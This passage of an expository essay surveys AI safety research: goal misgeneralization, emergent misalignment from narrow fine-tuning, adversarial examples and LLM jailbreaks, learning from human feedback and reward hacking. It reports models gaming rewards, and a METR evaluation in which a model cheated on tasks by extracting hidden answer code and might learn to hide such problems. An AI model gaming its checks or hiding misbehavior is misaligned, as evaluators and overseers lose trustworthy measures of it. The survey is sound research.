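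The experimenters tested this method in a small grid. One simulated agent walked efficiently to the square where the goal used to be, and the calculation gave a probability of more than 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorized a single route and moved at random after they changed its starting point, and the calculation gave it a probability of about 7%. The method distinguishes the two failures well in a grid, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it is hard to decide which goals to include.

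Goal misgeneralization could be seen as ordinary shortcut learning, as when an image classifier recognizes cows by the grass around them because grass matched the right answer in training. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged the resemblance but argued that goal misgeneralization is worth distinguishing because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent can cause only accidents.

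The remedy was also familiar. When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often at test time. Rohin Shah, who had suggested the term "goal misgeneralization", repeated the experiment with colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). They found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a different algorithm generalized correctly without any reward information in the new levels, although it kept learning there.

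But more variety didn't always work so quickly. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, the experimenters varied the cheese's position within a region in one corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. They also knew what to vary, because they had created the ambiguity themselves. A more complex system may have learned to seek any of the many things that accompanied success in training, and its designer may not know which.

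### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took models that had previously behaved well and fine-tuned them on code with security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts that had nothing to do with programming. The effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a coding version of the Chinese model Qwen.

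The controls help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code was not enough to produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code in an educational context did not have it either. This suggests that the models learned something from the apparent purpose of the code, which differs between a programmer who slips a vulnerability into someone's software and a teacher who was asked for an example of one.

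Researchers have since found the effect with other data and models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned responses from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activations toward honesty reduced the rate to 21–24%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which reviews earlier work, describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that change the model only slightly.

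*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Most models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of the task performance. The strong effect in Llama 3.3, a much smaller model, makes a simple size threshold unlikely. Differences in the training data, the length of training and the definition of "consistent" could all help explain why the results differ.

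One explanation is that a pretrained model can already represent many kinds of character, and the narrow examples bring out a bad one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activations that seemed to correspond to such a persona. Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful data made 27.7% of the model's responses misaligned. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the figure to zero, while removing a random set of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, also caused broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that removal reduced misalignment in models of two other sizes.

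This is strong evidence that the directions play a causal role, at least in the models tested, but it does not explain why training on narrow data activates them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the side effects. They found no run that fitted the training data as well and behaved better in general. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, because early stopping gives up some performance on the task. They also found that they could use a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answer would be afterward, so the outcome depends partly on what the model had learned earlier.

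Measuring the effect is difficult, partly because a model can lose competence and acquire a wrong goal at the same time. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the misalignment rate for the same responses, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. In the persona experiment, removing the directions also raised the responses' average coherence from 85.9 to 96.3, so the misaligned model had also become somewhat less coherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes measuring eight kinds of misaligned behavior alongside capability, and comparing each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one.

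It is also unclear whether an emergently misaligned model has a goal in the sense that the CoinRun agent does. That agent pursued one identifiable outcome across many levels, whereas a language model that gives harmful answers on many subjects may have adopted a way of responding without aiming at any particular outcome.

### Who studies wrong goals

Safety-motivated researchers started this work. Langosco and colleagues traced the idea to online discussions from 2016 about advanced AI and to a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. They met through the AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers. The camp and Open Philanthropy funded the project, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported one of the authors. The games came from a mainstream benchmark for generalization in reinforcement learning. Out-of-distribution failures were already a large subject, but the authors knew of no earlier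 academic work that focused on goal misgeneralization.

It is harder to say who has done most of the work since 2025. Researchers who have studied emergent misalignment include Betley and colleagues, the groups led by Turner, Soligo and Zhang, and Drake and Eberstadt, but none of the paper counts gives a separate figure for the topic or divides its researchers by motive. Some of the newer work addresses ordinary commercial concerns. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* advises companies that fine-tune large models to check their alignment during training, and advises providers to give customers access to intermediate versions. A company that trains a model on its own data has an obvious reason to care if the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same advice would appeal to someone worried about advanced AI, so it shows only that mainstream researchers now have a motive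 to take up the problem.

These experiments are more relevant to AI safety than most work on distribution shift, because they examine what a capable system does when its training has not determined its behavior. They are still simplified, since the experimenters chose ambiguous games or harmful training data to produce the failure. Researchers have made quick progress on remedies for known cases, such as moving the coin or stopping training early, but they still cannot reliably predict which goal a system will learn from a given set of training data.

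## Adversarial robustness

A classifier that copes with fog and new cameras may still fail on an adversarial example, an input designed to fool it. In a well-known case, shown in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), an unnoticeable change to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon. Thousands of papers deal with this problem, so it is a good test of whether mainstream researchers' attention leads to a solution.

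Networks can misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found that one network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples with an average confidence of 97.6%. They thought that networks were vulnerable because they respond too linearly to their inputs, which lets many small effects add up. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. If a tiny change to each number moves a label's score by only 0.003 in the same direction, the score moves by about 9 in total, which can be enough to change the answer. Researchers still do not fully agree on the cause of the vulnerability.

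### Training on the worst case

The most durable defense is adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images as well as, or instead of, the originals. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed its goal as

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and L is the penalty for a poor answer. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow any change that moves each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. In the inner part (max), the attacker looks for the most damaging allowed change. In the outer part (min), the developer looks for a network for which even that change does little damage, on average over the images.

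Suppose a network gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 0.90, but the worst allowed change to the photograph reduces this to 0.10. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the photograph's penalty is 0.105 in ordinary training and 2.303 in adversarial training, which uses the altered version. Because training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, adversarial training pushes it strongly towards labelling the altered photograph correctly too.

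If the penalty were small for every allowed change, no attack within the limit could succeed. Developers can only approximate the largest penalty, so they can't guarantee this. Mądry and colleagues found that the approximation worked well in practice if the network was large enough. Their best network for handwritten digits was more than 89% accurate against their strongest attacks, and their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited other researchers to try to break theirs.

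### Defenses that failed under stronger tests

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network, so researchers attack the network and count the images it still labels correctly, which gives an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly, and a weak attack makes it mislabel 20 of those. Its robust accuracy appears to be 70%. If a stronger attack makes it mislabel 60 of the 90, its robust accuracy is at most 30%.

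Many published defenses seemed to work only because their designers had tested them against weak attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested nine defenses that the ICLR conference had accepted that year. Seven of them disrupted the calculations that standard attacks depend on, so those attacks missed adversarial examples that still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Without added adversarial training, four of the seven had an accuracy of 0% under these attacks. The other two defenses both used adversarial training, and the one from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, in line with its original claim.

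The field responded by improving its tests. In 2017 almost no defenses were tested against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defense, but by 2020 nearly all were. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined thirteen defenses from the three main machine learning conferences and circumvented them all. Most of the defenses did not improve robustness even partially. The attacks required no new technical tools, so the original designers could have found the same weaknesses. All but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

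Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they chose them before they knew the results, and every defense had passed peer review. Peer review and better testing habits had not been enough to separate working defenses from broken ones.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard to make claims of robustness comparable. It tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and records a lower score if anyone finds a stronger attack. It also excludes some types of defense that tend to obstruct attacks without making a network more robust. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for each year in which the record rose.

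| Year | Main features | Accuracy, unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| 2018 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2019 | Additional unlabeled images | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| 2020 | Larger network, additional images | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 2021 | More varied training images | 92.2 | 66.6 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3 | 71.1 |
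| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7 | 73.7 |

This is real progress, but it has been slow since 2020 and has relied heavily on more data and computation. In April 2026 the leaderboard had no entry dated later than 2024. Many researchers had moved on to language models by then, so the record may have stood partly because fewer people were trying to beat it.

The 2024 record came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also asked why such a simple problem remained unsolved. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula to the results. With ideal synthetic images, it reduces to

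L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the penalty under attack, N is the size of the network and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. From this, Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

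A small test with human volunteers gave an unexpected reason for the ceiling. People also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like the objects they were labeled as. The benchmark therefore makes networks look somewhat further from human vision than they are. If 90% is the right target, the best network is about 16 points short of it, compared with 26 points short of a perfect score.

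### What robustness costs

Robust networks also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. Networks robust to attacks that limit the change to each color value were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points. Croce and colleagues also found that robust networks are often underconfident, so improving robustness, one of the mainstream's problems, can make calibration worse.

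This weakens the commercial argument for the prediction. If a service received 100,000 photographs, 100 of them from an attacker, the ordinary network would make about 5,300 errors at the rates in the table, including all 100 attacked photographs. The 2018 robust network would make about 12,900 errors and the 2024 one about 6,300. The 2024 network makes fewer errors than the ordinary one only if more than about 1.5% of the photographs come from an attacker. A bank might still choose it, because an error caused deliberately by a criminal can cost far more than an accidental one. But many companies would reasonably keep the ordinary network, whereas nearly all of them benefit from better performance under accidental distribution shift.

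### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Some safety-motivated researchers had a different reason not to work on the problem. According to FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, the safety community often assumed that adversarial robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable and general. FAR.AI disputed this assumption in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The assumption is stronger than the original prediction, since it does not require anyone to work on robustness.

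There were already reasons to doubt that high capability brings robustness. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, noted that attacks could often reduce a classifier to random guessing on tasks where it was normally more accurate than people. But an image classifier has a narrow skill and never faces an opponent in training. The board game Go is a fairer test. A Go program learns by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat it, and it looks ahead through possible moves before choosing one. If high capability made any system robust, one would expect it to make a Go program robust.

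In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and more than 99% when KataGo did not look ahead. It lost to human amateurs, so it was not beating KataGo by being better at Go in general. It had found a particular weakness, which other superhuman programs shared and human experts could learn to exploit.

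Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's core vulnerability persisted after further training against the attack. Similarly, image classifiers' defenses against known attacks often failed against the next one.

The result shows that superhuman performance at a narrow skill does not guarantee robustness. Greater capability may still help. FAR.AI acknowledged that pretraining makes image classifiers more robust, and that KataGo was known to struggle with positions that require careful counting. Its losses might reflect a gap in its Go skills that a more general system would not have. FAR.AI gave a 20% probability that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they would do so afterward and 35% that they never would. By "solve" it meant only that nobody could practically exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. These estimates are subjective, but they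 express far less confidence than the old assumption implied.

### Language models

In language models, the best-known version of the problem is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards should block. Another version is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. Researchers at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, several of whom had broken earlier image defenses, argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*).

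A wrong label on a photograph is easy to recognize, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. The attacker's options also have no clear limit. Researchers limited how much an attacker could change an image because a large change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, can change the correct label. But a language model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however the request is worded, so any text can count as an attack. In some studies the attacker may even retrain the model.

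The lack of a limit makes defenses harder to design and to measure. For image classifiers, automated attacks reliably found worse failures than people could, but Rando and colleagues report that people still do better than automated methods at attacking language models. Measured robustness is only an upper bound on actual robustness, so weaker automated attacks make it easier to overestimate a defense. Developers often respond by training a model on known attacks, which gives no assurance about new ones.

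Researchers commonly use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and this can bias the results in either direction. Some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the harmful answers the judge also misses. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers cannot always repeat a test.

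Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that the same dangerous information can take many forms, and that someone can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They also consider the reply that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful content under some attack.

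The difference between the two matters more as attempts become easier to make. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting through. A company can reduce this risk by adding filters around the model and blocking users who keep trying. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect people, but warn that outsiders can't thoroughly test systems that are complicated and secret. The layers may make commercial sense even though the model itself remains vulnerable.

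### Attention, origin and progress

Adversarial robustness has been studied extensively. Croce and colleagues report more than 3,000 papers on it, and contributors include universities, Google and an American national laboratory. Mądry and colleagues gave face recognition, malware detection and self-driving cars as reasons for their work, which are ordinary commercial and security concerns.

Along with calibration, adversarial robustness also has the clearest mainstream origin of the problems considered so far. Researchers were studying how to get spam past filters in 2004, and the work on image classifiers that started the modern field appeared in 2013, three years before *Concrete Problems*. Safety-motivated researchers joined later and made some distinctive contributions, including the Go experiments. Motives are harder to separate in the work on language models, because a company such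 as Anthropic has both commercial and safety reasons to prevent jailbreaks.

The prediction was wrong about progress. After more than a decade of research, the best CIFAR-10 network still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, under a limit that real attackers can ignore. Attention, prestige and a precise definition of success were not enough to solve the problem.

The failure does not by itself show that more safety-motivated researchers should have worked on the problem. In 2023, FAR.AI judged that adversarial robustness was crowded and difficult, and it was more enthusiastic about a neglected alternative, alignment methods that still work when some of the systems involved are vulnerable. This is the same division-of-labor reasoning, except that it assumes mainstream researchers will try to solve robustness and may not succeed.

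### A toy problem or an early warning?

Croce and colleagues call resistance to small image changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Real attackers can also alter the object itself or choose an unusual photograph, and a network that resists one kind of change may be no better at resisting another. On this view, much of the literature improved scores for resistance to small changes, which have little to do with safety.

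FAR.AI's argument for the opposite view resembles Hendrycks's worry about AI systems that exploit errors in a learned proxy. Many proposals for aligning advanced systems use one model to train or check another. The model being trained could earn approval for bad behavior by finding inputs that the checker gets wrong, much as an attacker finds an image that fools a classifier. Because the training process itself searches for whatever scores well, this could happen without a human attacker or any intent to deceive. FAR.AI rated this risk high for systems that learn from a model of human preferences, and lower for systems that only imitate examples.

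The failures are convincingly similar, but that does not mean that the old defenses will help. Training against every small pixel change has no direct equivalent for text, because nobody can list the changes to train against. Image research has been more useful for learning how to test a defense. By 2020, researchers had learned that a defense could survive its designers' attacks and still fail against someone else's. Rando and colleagues describe the same overestimates in defenses for language models. They recommend that scientists return to narrow, precisely defined problems, even artificial ones, because progress on those can at least be measured.

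## Reward misspecification and learning from human feedback

A model is reward hacking when it gains approval by exploiting its checker's mistakes, and it can also exploit flaws in a reward that designers write by hand. In the 2010s, safety-motivated researchers responded by developing ways to learn rewards from people's judgments, and AI companies adopted these methods. Few researchers studied reward hacking itself at first, and it still occurs in current models.

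### Rewards are hard to write down

In reinforcement learning, designers usually write the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell considered the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from observed behavior. They thought this could help a machine learn a skill from an expert, or help scientists find out what a natural system is optimizing.

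The main difficulty was that many reward functions fit the same behavior. A driver who keeps to the speed limit may care about safety, fuel or fines. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every behavior then earns the same amount. Ng and Russell therefore preferred functions under which the observed behavior earns much more than the alternatives.

Designers often use a proxy, something easy to measure that roughly matches what they want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers wanted it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more than human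 players on average. DeepMind (2020) explained this as a failure of reward shaping, in which designers reward intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. The rewards for hitting targets had changed which strategy was best.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei suggested in their OpenAI post that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going in circles.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

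Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind soon tested a method based on such feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy, or rule for choosing actions, to maximize the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model.
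2. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. The researchers train the reward model to predict all the choices that people have made so far.

The reward model gives each clip a total reward r and converts the difference between two clips into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If clip a has a reward of 2 and clip b a reward of 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers a is 0.73. If the person chooses a, the reward model's penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses b, the penalty is 1.31, and training raises b's reward relative to a's. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

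With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never received the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per game, they improved substantially on most of the seven video games but often fell short of agents trained on the real score. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

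The method could also produce reward hacking itself. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes led the agent to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which made for very long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behavior changes.

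Christiano and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems* and wrote that communicating people's actual objectives to agents would be a significant step toward addressing concerns about misalignment. Academic researchers had already been training agents on human ratings and rankings for years, and their 2017 algorithm followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. Christiano and colleagues' main contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks and much more complex tasks.

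### From summaries to instructions

OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on feedback learned to write longer summaries.

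To keep the model from drifting toward text that the reward model could not judge, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π is the probability that the model now gives the summary, and π₀ is the probability it gave the summary before reinforcement learning. With β = 0.05, a summary that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points. The penalty protects against distribution shift by keeping the summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data.

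Paul Christiano led the team, which wrote in its paper that the work was motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. The team thought that invented facts in a summary were low-risk and easy to spot, but that mistakes would become subtler and more dangerous as AI systems took on important tasks.

The method reached paying customers with InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model and then the final policy. Most of the requests came from users of OpenAI's service.

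The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the information supplied, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, but the researchers greatly reduced this drop by mixing in more of the original training.

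InstructGPT came from OpenAI's Alignment team, so it began as safety work. It also had obvious commercial value, because it followed instructions better and a small InstructGPT model could outperform a much larger model that cost more to run.

### Removing the reward model

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model, direct preference optimization (DPO). The penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used makes this possible. For any reward r, the policy that does best after the penalty is proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

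r(x, y) = β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

That last term cancels when both answers respond to the same request, so the comparison formula becomes

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β ln[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β ln[π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)])

This formula contains only the language model's own probabilities, which developers can adjust directly to fit people's choices. For example, if β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of answer a and halved that of answer b, the difference inside the brackets is 0.5 × ln 4, or 0.69. The formula then predicts that people prefer a to b two-thirds of the time.

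*InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, treats DPO as one of several established options. Another option requires only that each answer be labeled desirable or undesirable, not compared with another answer. By then, preference training had become a normal tool for researchers working on other subjects.

### When optimizing a proxy makes things worse

Economists had long known the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that researchers had often observed reward hacking but had not studied it systematically. They built nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on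 the proxies and measured how well the agents performed on the true objective.

In five of the nine cases, true performance fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five it fell suddenly, when agents above a certain size adopted a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge from a ramp, which slowed the highway slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but kept that car from completing its commute. For example, if ten cars travel at 25 meters per second when one of them merges, but the other nine travel at 30 when it waits, stopping it raises the average across all ten cars from 25 to 27.

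In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, so a designer could easily have thought the proxy was adequate. Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. In the Atari game, when the proxy rewarded survival with as little shooting as possible, more capable agents did well on both the proxy and the true reward, although some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane in place.

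Can a designer find a proxy that is safe to optimize? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be the average total rewards that a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy score but make the true result worse. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, changing which rooms the robot cleans can't raise the proxy score and leave the owner worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning just the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would benefit more from the other two.

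Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. This is because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two reward functions use genuinely different weights, some small change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

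With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies generally exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a condition in this result. It also extended the theory to agents that plan using a learned model of their environment, for which it found a similar impossibility result but no matching guarantee for finite policy sets.

The impossibility result is weaker than it sounds, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if no realistic training process would find the harmful policy. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, proposed a looser definition that starts from a reference policy, such as the system's ordinary behavior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that the proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes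 it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether training will make the system worse.

### Measuring overoptimization

Developers often want to know how far they can optimize a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Measuring this with people would require a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimized language models against the proxies, and recorded how the gold reward changed.

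The gold reward rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues, all at OpenAI, fitted the curves with two formulas. One was for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, and the other was for reinforcement learning (RL):

R_best-of-n(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gold reward, and α and β are fitted constants. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's outputs have changed from the original ones. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

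With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward is 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000, and 1.16 for the best of 60,000. It falls at 60,000 because, with so many answers, the one with the highest proxy score is more likely to have a proxy score that is too high. Gao and colleagues developed the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions were correct up to 60,000.

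They thought that the β term mostly reflected distribution shift. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might also reward answers that are far too long, and they had seen optimized models write such answers. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. Their formula suggests that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during RL would help too, as Christiano and colleagues had found.

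Gao and colleagues found that the widely used KL penalty only stopped the optimization earlier and did not give a better gold reward for the same amount of change in the policy, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. Laidlaw later reported that a different way of keeping a policy close to a reference policy beat existing methods in realistic simulations.

Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models did not overoptimize more than smaller ones, which seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and said that neither model was powerful enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Their experiment also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want, because the gold reward model is correct by definition.

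Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula that describes it in RL also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### Cheating on tests

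A reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. An AI agent may then pass the check without solving the problem, much as the boat scored points without finishing the race. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found so much of this behavior in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's ability.

METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate depended almost entirely on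 how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as successes | Over 270 | Not given |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. In a simplified example, a model honestly completes three of ten tasks, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three of six) if the evaluator discards the attempts in which the model cheated. Discarding such attempts also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR did not consider the results of any of the three methods robust.

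METR did not trace the cheating to a particular part of the model's training, and it noted that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported other misbehavior, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. But it warned that a future model with far fewer visible problems could be more worrying, since it might have learned to hide them.

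Reward hacking may also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025 Anthropic linked it to emergent misalignment in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. *School of Reward Hacks*, from the same year, reported that models that learn to hack harmless tasks also misbehave in other ways. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites both. In earlier experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers chose the harmful data themselves. A flawed reward could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, which makes the problem harder to avoid.

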